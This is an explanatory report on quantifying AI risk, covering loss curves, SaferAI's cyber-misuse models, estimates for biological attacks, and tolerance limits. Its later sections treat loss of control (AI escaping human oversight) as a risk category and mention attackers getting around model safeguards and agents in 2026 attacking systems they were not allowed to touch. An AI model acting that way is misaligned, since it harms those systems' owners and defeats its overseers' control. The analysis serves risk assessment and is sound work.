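Hubbard and Seiersen answer most of these objections by arguing that people who use heat maps make the same guesses without writing them down. Someone who places a severe incident in the row for 2% to 20% a year must have a view about its probability. If that person can't tell 1% from 4%, they can't be sure the incident belongs in that row. And if the rows have only labels such as "possible", no later event can show that the choice was wrong.

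Heat maps also rely on guesswork, and their scoring adds errors of its own. But someone who chooses the row for 2% to 20% makes a weaker claim than someone who writes 2%, and is more likely to be correct. A curve built from single probabilities doesn't show that uncertainty. An analyst can show it by asking for a range for each probability and drawing a band around the curve.

Readers may also trust a graph more than they should. A director who would question a red square might accept 0.78% because it came from a computer. Vatanpour and colleagues advise using a heat map's results to inform decisions but not to drive them, which is sensible advice for loss curves too.

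A method can be better than a heat map and still not be good enough for the decision at hand. For the most extreme risks, Taleb advises limiting the damage instead of trying to predict the event. The example company could ask whether it would survive losing $1bn, and what would help it survive, without first agreeing whether the annual chance of that loss is 0.026% or 0.06%. It would still need some idea of the probability to decide how much to pay for that protection.

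### Do people make better decisions with numbers?

The best evidence for quantified methods comes from simpler tasks. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared predictions by clinicians and other experts with those of a statistical formula or similar fixed rule, for outcomes such as medical diagnoses and people's future behaviour. The formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in only 6% to 16%.

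Those results support letting a computer combine the information, since people do so inconsistently. They are less relevant to how accurate that information is, because most such formulas come from many past cases with known outcomes, whereas an expert has to guess the 2% chance of a severe incident.

Research on decomposition, or splitting a hard estimate into easier parts, is closer to what FAIR users do. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme numerical answers that people were very unsure about, but not on six others. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, with similar results. On the easier problems, splitting often made the estimates less accurate. This supports the Open Group's advice to split a risk only when there are better data for the parts. However, the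 participants were estimating quantities with known answers, not the probability of a future attack.

There is less evidence on whether quantitative methods improve companies' results. Hubbard cites a doctoral thesis by Fiona Macmillan (2000), which found that oil companies using more sophisticated quantitative methods tended to perform better. Successful companies can also afford more analysts, so the methods may not have caused the difference.

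No published trial appears to have compared the outcomes of real decisions made using simulated loss curves with those made using heat maps. Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether a heat map ranked infections correctly, and the experiments on reading graphs tested what people understood or how they chose buses. None of this shows whether a company loses less money after replacing its heat map.

A trial that measured severe incidents would have to be very large. Suppose switching to loss curves cut a company's annual chance of a severe incident from 2% to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 10,800 company-years in each group, or more than 2,000 companies using each method for five years.

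A laboratory trial would be much cheaper. Researchers could invent companies whose true risks they knew, give managers either a heat map or a loss curve, and ask them to spend a fixed budget on safeguards. They could then compare how much each group reduced the expected loss and how often it stayed within a stated tolerance. To test the whole method, the managers or their experts would have to estimate the risks from incomplete records, because supplying the true probabilities would leave out the guesswork that critics object to most.

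## How have AI harms been modelled this way so far?

The critics' objections are stronger for harm from AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from. Several research groups have tried to quantify it anyway. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built nine models of cyber attacks by people who use AI. Like the invented company's register, the models combine estimated ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, but they estimate the average damage per year and don't produce a loss exceedance curve.

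AI companies mostly manage severe risks by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once it reaches a set level of ability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that ability is only a source of risk and that a test score doesn't measure the resulting harm. Their method estimates uplift, which is how much using AI increases how often a harmful actor tries, their chance of success or the damage they do.

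### SaferAI's six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations. The researchers dropped those that were unrealistic or nearly identical, and favoured attacks that were already common, which are easier to estimate. This mostly leaves out new kinds of attack, such as malware run by an AI agent. The researchers thought these were a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

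Next, they describe each scenario with four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 targets a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1m of damage. The expected damage is $100m a year. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the total more than doubles, to $207m.

The chance of success is itself a product. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts them into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and gaining administrator rights. SaferAI includes the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and multiplies their probabilities:

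P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance that a stage succeeds if the one before it did. For ransomware attacks on small businesses without AI, the researchers' best guesses included 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting data worth stealing. Multiplying these gives a 31.5% chance that all three stages succeed. If AI raised the first figure to 60%, that chance would rise to 37.8%.

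When an attacker can try two routes to the same goal, the model uses the chance that at least one succeeds, calculated like the chance of at least one loss from the register's independent risks.

In the third step, the researchers estimate each factor assuming AI gives attackers no useful help. They use incident reports, official and industry statistics and case studies, and an expert reviews the estimates. To test this review, they gave one expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he questioned all three. For example, they had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had warned him that some values might be false.

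The fourth step brings in AI through benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The researchers ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picked five.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve a given benchmark task but none harder. They repeat this for all five tasks, which links benchmark results to each factor. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can then use its score to estimate the factors without convening the experts again.

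The last step is to turn the experts' answers into distributions and run the simulation. As in the IDEA protocol described earlier, each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The software fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1, to probabilities, and a PERT distribution to quantities such as the number of attackers. For the PERT distribution, it takes the best guess as the most likely value, then searches for a minimum and maximum that make the probability of falling within the expert's range equal to the stated confidence. Simulated values can therefore fall outside the expert's range, but not above the fitted maximum.

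In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Using one expert per run gives 16 times the baseline in half the runs and the baseline in the rest, an average of 8.5 times the baseline. Picking a new expert for each factor would give an average of only about five times the baseline, because most runs would mix the first expert's high answers with the second's lower ones.

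### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 cyber security experts they approached took part, and these experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That one scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, followed by a discussion and a second round.

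The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same figure for all five tasks.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts seem to have recognised when they were outliers, and others didn't. (An outlier can still be right, so this doesn't measure calibration.)

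For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic. They told it to answer as five different security specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

They tested this substitute on the scenario the nine experts had estimated. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if the AI's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the experts', its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the full simulation, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI's.

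Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which estimates were better. But the AI was sometimes inconsistent, predicting less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task even though it had been told that this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Its five simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this isn't strong evidence of accuracy, since all five sets of answers came from the same model.

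### What the nine models found

With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated average damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attackers | Attack | Average damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing and email fraud | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Low-skilled criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| Low-skilled criminals | Stealing passwords for resale | Higher |
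| Organised criminals | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| Organised criminals | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| Highly capable groups | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Highly capable groups | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Leading states | Espionage | Lower |

The top result is only weakly linked to the benchmarks, because neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money). The AI estimators had to infer an AI's skill at phishing from its performance on hacking tasks and from prior information about existing models.

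Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The AI estimators predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, for example by misleading them. The prompt published with the method may have encouraged this answer, because it included a reminder that an AI's errors take time to fix and make failure more likely.

The other reason is a side effect of how the estimators stated their uncertainty. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very high values that raised the mean. The AI estimators tended to give narrower, more symmetric ranges. Suppose the baseline for a ransom is a PERT distribution from almost nothing to $14m, with a most likely value of $1m, which gives a mean of $3m. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely ransom to $1.25m but gives a distribution from $0.5m to $2.5m, the mean falls to $1.33m. The simulation would then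 show AI more than halving the average ransom, although the estimator expected ransoms to rise.

Modellers would avoid this problem if they asked estimators how much AI multiplies each factor, then applied the answer to the baseline distribution. An estimator who expected no change would leave the risk unchanged.

Outside evidence also points against the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on targets such as government agencies and technology companies. This group evidently found AI more useful than the simulated experts predicted, though one campaign doesn't prove that espionage did more damage overall.

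The researchers also measured how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared the logarithms of the changes. If AI doubled the chance of success and raised the damage by 41%, for example, the chance of success would account for two-thirds of the increase. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The AI estimators thought that more frequent attacks would run into limits such as a lack of infrastructure and a greater risk of arrest.

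Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would help attackers move on to larger targets. The modelled results showed no clear shift for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of groups attacking large sites rose relative to the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large sites rose less.

None of the models accounts for improvements defenders might make in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the models can help with relative questions, such as which defences to prioritise. Even those comparisons need care, because the narrower ranges may have helped reverse the direction of two results.

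### AI has passed the October 2025 level

The models cover two levels of AI ability. The lower level represents the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and an OpenAI coding agent completed 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. At the upper level, an AI can reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks, and the estimated damage is significantly higher.

Scores on Cybench had already risen quickly, from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. AI has since moved well past the lower level. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level for cyber capability. Jackson and colleagues summarise a version of OpenAI's policy in which a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

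A model with the ability described in OpenAI's designation could probably solve most of the tasks in both benchmarks, although the designation isn't itself a benchmark score. The upper-level estimates are therefore probably the better guide now, at least for attackers who can get such a model. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, either because they use an open model or because they get around a closed model's safeguards. A fifth factor could represent the chance that attackers get this full use.

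At least one of SaferAI's predictions can be tested. One ransomware model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, groups will on average carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI, because AI and criminal tactics are both changing quickly.

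### The earlier pilot study

SaferAI first tried linking benchmarks to risk in a pilot study published in March 2025. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group completes just one stage of an attack, creating malware and installing it on a large American company's systems. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The pilot's experts raised it to 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% with an AI that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks.

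At that time, leading models could reliably solve most of the Cybench tasks that the fastest human team had solved in 32 minutes or less, but only a few of the longer ones. Only 14 tasks were that short, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have passed that level when it completed 55% of the benchmark seven months later.

Only five experts' answers remained after the exclusions mentioned earlier, three from one discussion group and two from another. For a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the experts in the first group settled on 55% to 60%, and both experts in the second settled on 33%. The first group thought an AI able to solve such a task would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought competition puzzles were too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which has to handle many connected problems.

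The average of the five answers, 48%, doesn't represent either group's view, and more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as trials that measure how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Bands instead of estimates

When experts disagree this much, an analyst may prefer to give only a rough size for each probability. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, it uses bands that span orders of magnitude, and calculates the likelihood of a harmful scenario from three probabilities:

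P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If these three probabilities are 20%, 5% and 10%, their product is 0.1%. But if each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%, so it is more honest to report a range than to report 0.1%.

The method then combines the likelihood with a level of harm, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix. This matrix is a heat map that uses defined odds instead of labels such as "possible". Defined odds make the ratings easier to check, but the matrix still has the range compression Cox described.

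An analyst could turn such bands into a rough F-N curve for deaths. Suppose one scenario has a 1% to 10% annual chance of killing between 100 and 1,000 people, and another has a 0.1% to 1% chance of killing between 1,000 and 10,000. If only one of them can happen in a given year, the chance of at least 100 deaths is between 1.1% and 11%, and the chance of more than 1,000 is between 0.1% and 1%. The second range may be enough to show that the chance of more than 1,000 deaths exceeds a limit of 0.01%, but it can't show whether it exceeds a limit of 0.5%.

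### Estimates for biological attacks

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) starts from hypothetical results of capability tests. In an example of the approach from Murray and colleagues, a hypothetical trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The analyst then estimates how much this would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025) takes a similar approach to self-spreading malware.

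The effect of a ten-point rise depends heavily on what share of students could already do the work. With AI, the number of capable people would be 11 times as high if that share were 1%, but only 1.5 times as high if it were 20%. The probability of an attack also depends on how many capable people want to cause an epidemic and on what else they would need to succeed, neither of which the trial measures.

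The absence of such attacks in the past puts a loose upper limit on their baseline probability. If the annual chance had been 5.8%, there would still have been a 5% chance of going 50 years without one. A record from before AI also can't show how much AI has changed the odds.

Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to have expertise in both AI and biology than in both AI and cyber security, which may also make biological estimates harder to obtain than cyber ones.

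### A network that updates

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to judge when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, with the benchmark score at the top. Jackson's team would add other evidence, such as incident reports and the results of experts' attempts to misuse the AI.

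New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that an AI lets amateurs run a complete attack. They then see a test result that is three times as likely if the AI has this ability as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 25%, and the estimates for any harm that depends on it also rise.

The network would mainly output a probability for each of several named states, such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Jackson and colleagues criticise heat maps for relying on subjective interpretation and being too coarse to show small changes, but their own states could have the same weakness unless someone defines them precisely. If "intolerable" meant more than $1bn of damage in a year, its probability would be one point on an exceedance curve. A probability based on a panel's own judgement of what is intolerable would be hard to check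 or to compare with anything else.

They also say that Monte Carlo simulation usually needs established historical data, which they see as a reason to prefer Bayesian networks. But SaferAI runs Monte Carlo simulations through Bayesian networks and uses experts' estimates where data are missing, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between the two. The quality of those estimates limits the accuracy of both methods. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objective data yet for validating such a network, and that someone would have to keep revising its structure as attackers changed their methods.

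### From an average to a curve

None of this work yields a loss exceedance curve as it stands:

| Work | What it estimates | What a curve would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, nine cyber models | Average annual damage, with a range | How losses vary between years and between attacks |
| Murray and colleagues, pilot study | The chance of completing one stage | The other stages, the number of attacks and the damage |
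| Wisakanto and colleagues | A band of likelihood and a level of harm | Narrower bands |
| Righetti | The change in one scenario's probability | The range of possible harm, and other scenarios |
| Jackson and colleagues | The probability of each named state | States defined by amounts of loss |

SaferAI's models come closest to producing a loss exceedance curve. They give the probability that *average* annual cyber damage exceeds a given amount, which is easy to mistake for the probability that damage in a single year exceeds it. The method's stated aim is to support claims about the second probability.

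Risk C in the invented company's register, which has an expected annual loss of about $2.9m, shows the difference. If the experts were certain of its annual probability and average cost, a simulation like SaferAI's would give $2.9m in every run. If they thought the annual probability was between 1% and 4%, the results would range from $1.4m to $5.7m. No run would come close to $100m, although the company has a 0.77% chance each year of losing more than that from risk C.

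An average is less misleading when there are many small, independent attacks. If a thousand phishing attacks succeed every year, each year's total damage will usually be fairly close to the average. The damage from rare, severe sabotage attacks varies much more from year to year.

The simulation needs a second loop to produce a curve. The outer loop would draw the factors from the experts' distributions, as the simulation does now. For each set of factors, an inner loop would simulate many years of attacks and losses, as the company's simulation does. Murray and colleagues list this two-level simulation as a possible extension, which they left out to keep their first version simple.

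The experts would also have to estimate how much worse the worst attacks are than a typical one. SaferAI asked them for the average damage per attack and their uncertainty about that average, which don't show how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is likely to have a heavy tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately. They also say that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount of harm to an average.

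## Could catastrophic AI risk be held to a tolerance curve?

A tolerance curve for catastrophic AI risk would give the highest annual probability society will accept of AI killing more than a given number of people, such as 100, 10,000 or a million. A regulator could easily draw one, but it is harder to show that a particular AI system keeps the risk below it. Loss data make this partly possible for cyber attacks, but there are hardly any data on biological attacks. For loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and do large-scale harm themselves, forecasters' estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

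### What developers have committed to

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies against practices in other high-risk industries. Almost all scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance, and Meta scored highest at 22%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and hardly any had sought outside advice or public input on it.

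OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. The definition therefore gives a point's horizontal position on a tolerance curve but not its height.

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of tolerance curves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were using up to April 2026, and none of that wording gives a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without a figure. Anthropic left its cyber category undefined in an earlier version and dropped it in the February 2026 revision.

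Anthropic kept two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but has acknowledged a problem with their wording. In the document it published with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that under a literal reading of the thresholds, many existing models already give significant help to people working on novel weapons. It didn't think this reading matched the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text.

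California's SB 53 gives developers little reason to be more precise about how much risk they accept. It allows fines of up to $1m when a company breaks its own published policy, so a company that never states an acceptable probability of catastrophe can't be fined for exceeding it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries do have numerical risk limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once every 20 years. In Britain, the annual risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

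Copying another industry's limit would still leave a wide range to choose from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Aircraft and reactor engineers can list most of the ways their systems can fail and test the parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this isn't true of general-purpose AI. People use it for tasks its developers never planned, and the developers can't fully explain its decisions.

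### What the EU asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic" risk, a category that includes cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The estimate can be qualitative, and they may express it as a score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. A developer could therefore submit a full exceedance curve or a single cell labelled "unlikely" and "high impact".

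The Code's acceptance criteria depend mainly on a model's capabilities. Developers define measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow a safety margin. They can add risk estimates to the tiers, but the Code doesn't set a maximum probability for any amount of harm.

It also requires "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues note. Experts don't currently agree on what the state of the art is. If most developers submitted distributions, a regulator could argue that a coloured grid no longer met that standard.

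### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI system could cause harm, and work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds.

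Suppose a regulator lets each AI model add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. If analysts estimate that a model able to guide novices through a certain laboratory procedure would add 0.05 points, that ability becomes the threshold for requiring safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk. The developer can test each new model for the ability, which is much easier than estimating the risk from scratch.

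Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform such decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total. That would make it harder to tune the total to meet the limit, but someone at the company would still choose the assessors and multiply their estimates.

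How much risk a limit allows also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. US regulators once gave rocket launches three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer with a separate limit for each of ten kinds of attack could meet every one and still exceed the total risk the regulator would accept. A 12-month limit could also miss a weapons project that takes three years.

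Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the risk that AI adds to an existing danger, and they recognise that choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose two competing models would each help an attacker equally well. Withdrawing only one would change nothing, because the attacker could use the other. Each developer could truthfully report that its model adds no risk, even though the two models together add all of it. A public tolerance therefore has to apply to the combined risk from all developers, as a company's tolerance applies to its total losses and not to each department's.

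### Expected harm as the measure

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare developers' cyber thresholds. They calculate the increase in expected harm due to AI much as SaferAI's models do, then adjust it for how widely the developer releases its AI model.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500bn a year, with a 90% interval from $100bn to $1tn. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68bn a year. To bring the added cost below $1bn a year, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

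These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. They ran no simulation, so the $68bn has no uncertainty range. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1bn a year is more robust, since it holds even if cybercrime costs only $100bn.

The proposed threshold is based on a model's abilities. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even once within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six. OpenAI's policy classified GPT-5.5 as a high cyber risk, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

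The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent acting on a fluke. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval that Anterola and colleagues chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets this requirement, so it gives no extra protection. They also say the test would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That makes it robust, but it also means the threshold doesn't follow from any stated tolerance for harm.

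They don't estimate the harm from AI that automates AI research, because nobody has a usable model of what it would lead to. Instead, they propose a speed limit, which an AI model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for three months. This limit can't be plotted on a tolerance curve because it is measured in speed of progress rather than deaths or money.

### What an expected-harm limit loses

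Nearly three-quarters of the $68bn comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where most losses are small. The $1bn benchmark comes partly from SB 53, which addresses single incidents, so a model could add $68bn a year in losses without making a $1bn incident any more likely. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1bn only as a rough reference point.

A limit on total expected harm would also let a developer offset a greater chance of disaster by reducing fraud. Suppose better filters prevent $20bn of fraud a year, while a new ability adds a 0.1% annual chance of an attack that costs $10tn. The attack adds $10bn a year to expected harm, so the total falls by $10bn and the developer appears to have made the world safer. An exceedance curve would show the new 0.1% chance of losing $10tn, and a tolerance curve could cap that chance below 0.1%.

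Expected harms can be added together, so a regulator could divide a limit among developers and check the sum. But if the tail is as heavy as some of the cyber data suggest, expected harm depends on the maximum damage assumed. It is better to limit expected harm for routine crime and set a separate tolerance curve for catastrophes.

### Cyber attacks

Cyber misuse is the most promising place to start because some loss data exist, although they are poor. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6bn, about a thirtieth of the estimated global cost. Analysts can also watch AI systems attempt realistic attacks in simulated networks, and they can check predictions about frequent crimes within a year or two.

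Analysts would still have to extrapolate from ordinary incidents to much larger ones to get a catastrophe curve. Insurers' data on events with many victims would help them estimate the tail, and they could then estimate how AI shifts it. The resulting curve might be good enough to set a tolerance for a $10bn attack, but a $10tn attack would be so far beyond recorded losses that its estimated probability would depend almost entirely on the chosen distribution.

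Ignoring dependence between the stages of an attack adds another error. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three stages, and analysts think an AI is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of completing each stage, or weak, with a 20% chance. The average chance per stage is 50%, so treating the stages as independent gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three. The correct figure is 26%, the average of 51% for a strong AI and 0.8% for a weak one.

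### Biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and decided the evidence was too thin to support a number. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

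An AI can give a would-be attacker information, but the attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill. If the chances of getting the right information, obtaining the materials and producing a usable weapon are 50%, 10% and 10%, the chance of all three is 0.5%. Perfect information would raise it only to 1%, which is somewhat reassuring as long as the other two barriers hold. But if there are three independent ways to obtain the materials, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%, and the overall chance with perfect information is 2.7%. Automated laboratories and biological design software may also weaken the practical barriers.

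Most tests cover the information stages. Anthropic's trials, in which people plan an attack with or without AI, come closest to testing the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's warning level was a factor of two. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

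Even a precise ratio wouldn't give a point on a curve. Doubling a 1 in 10 million annual chance of an attack adds almost nothing, while doubling a 1 in 100 chance adds a full percentage point. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A tolerance for biological risk therefore needs a baseline probability, which nobody can observe.

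### Loss of control

AI has never escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there is no base rate, and the probabilities are people's judgements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

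A constant annual risk is a crude assumption, but it allows a comparison with the British nuclear limits. If an event kills everyone, each person's annual chance of dying in it equals the event's annual probability.

| Forecast | By 2100 | Each year, if constant | Against the British limits for one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 | Between the two limits |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | Between the two limits |
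| AI experts | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Concerned group | 20% | 1 in 350 | Unacceptable |

The forecasters disagree about whether the risk is tolerable, but none of the four figures is low enough to be "broadly acceptable". Under the British scheme, even the sceptics' figure would require further reductions wherever the cost was reasonable. The comparison makes AI look worse in one respect, because the limits are for one plant and the forecasts cover all AI, but dividing the sceptics' figure among ten developers would still leave each slightly above 1 in a million. It also understates how strict the limit for AI might be, because regulators often set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

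The comparison can't show that any of the forecasts is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, and AI experts may have entered the field because the danger worried them. A regulator should see the separate figures and ask whether the same decision makes sense under all of them.

### What incidents can add

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were involved in several incidents in 2026. Such incidents can help estimate the frequent end of the curve. Suppose developers report four cases in a year in which an agent attacked a system it wasn't supposed to touch. If the cases are independent and developers reported all of them, the 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1.4 to 9.2 a year. The interval is wide, but it rules out a claim that such failures happen only once a century.

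Four minor incidents provide very little evidence of how often a serious one will happen. Even if half of all such incidents were catastrophic, there would be a 6% chance that none of the first four was. Extrapolating from the sizes of four small losses would require assuming a loss distribution that nobody has tested for this kind of event.

The count is also hard to interpret. It may rise because agents have become more dangerous, because companies run more of them or because companies have started looking for incidents. A useful record would include the number of agents running, what access they had and what stopped them. Jackson and colleagues found that existing incident databases often lack these details and overrepresent cases that someone chose to publicise. Reports required under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act may improve these databases.

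### Models that change within months

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten attempts at the 32-step attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed six of ten, so a risk curve based on the best AI in February would have been out of date by spring.

If the annual rate of some catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every four months, the chance of it happening during the year is about 0.34%, and the rate reaches 0.8% by the end of the year. A developer that met a 0.2% tolerance in January would be well above it by December. The estimate therefore has to cover the AI models that developers expect to release during the year, and analysts have to repeat it whenever a release changes the forecast. Experts at the workshop doubted that the small number of people who build risk models could keep up.

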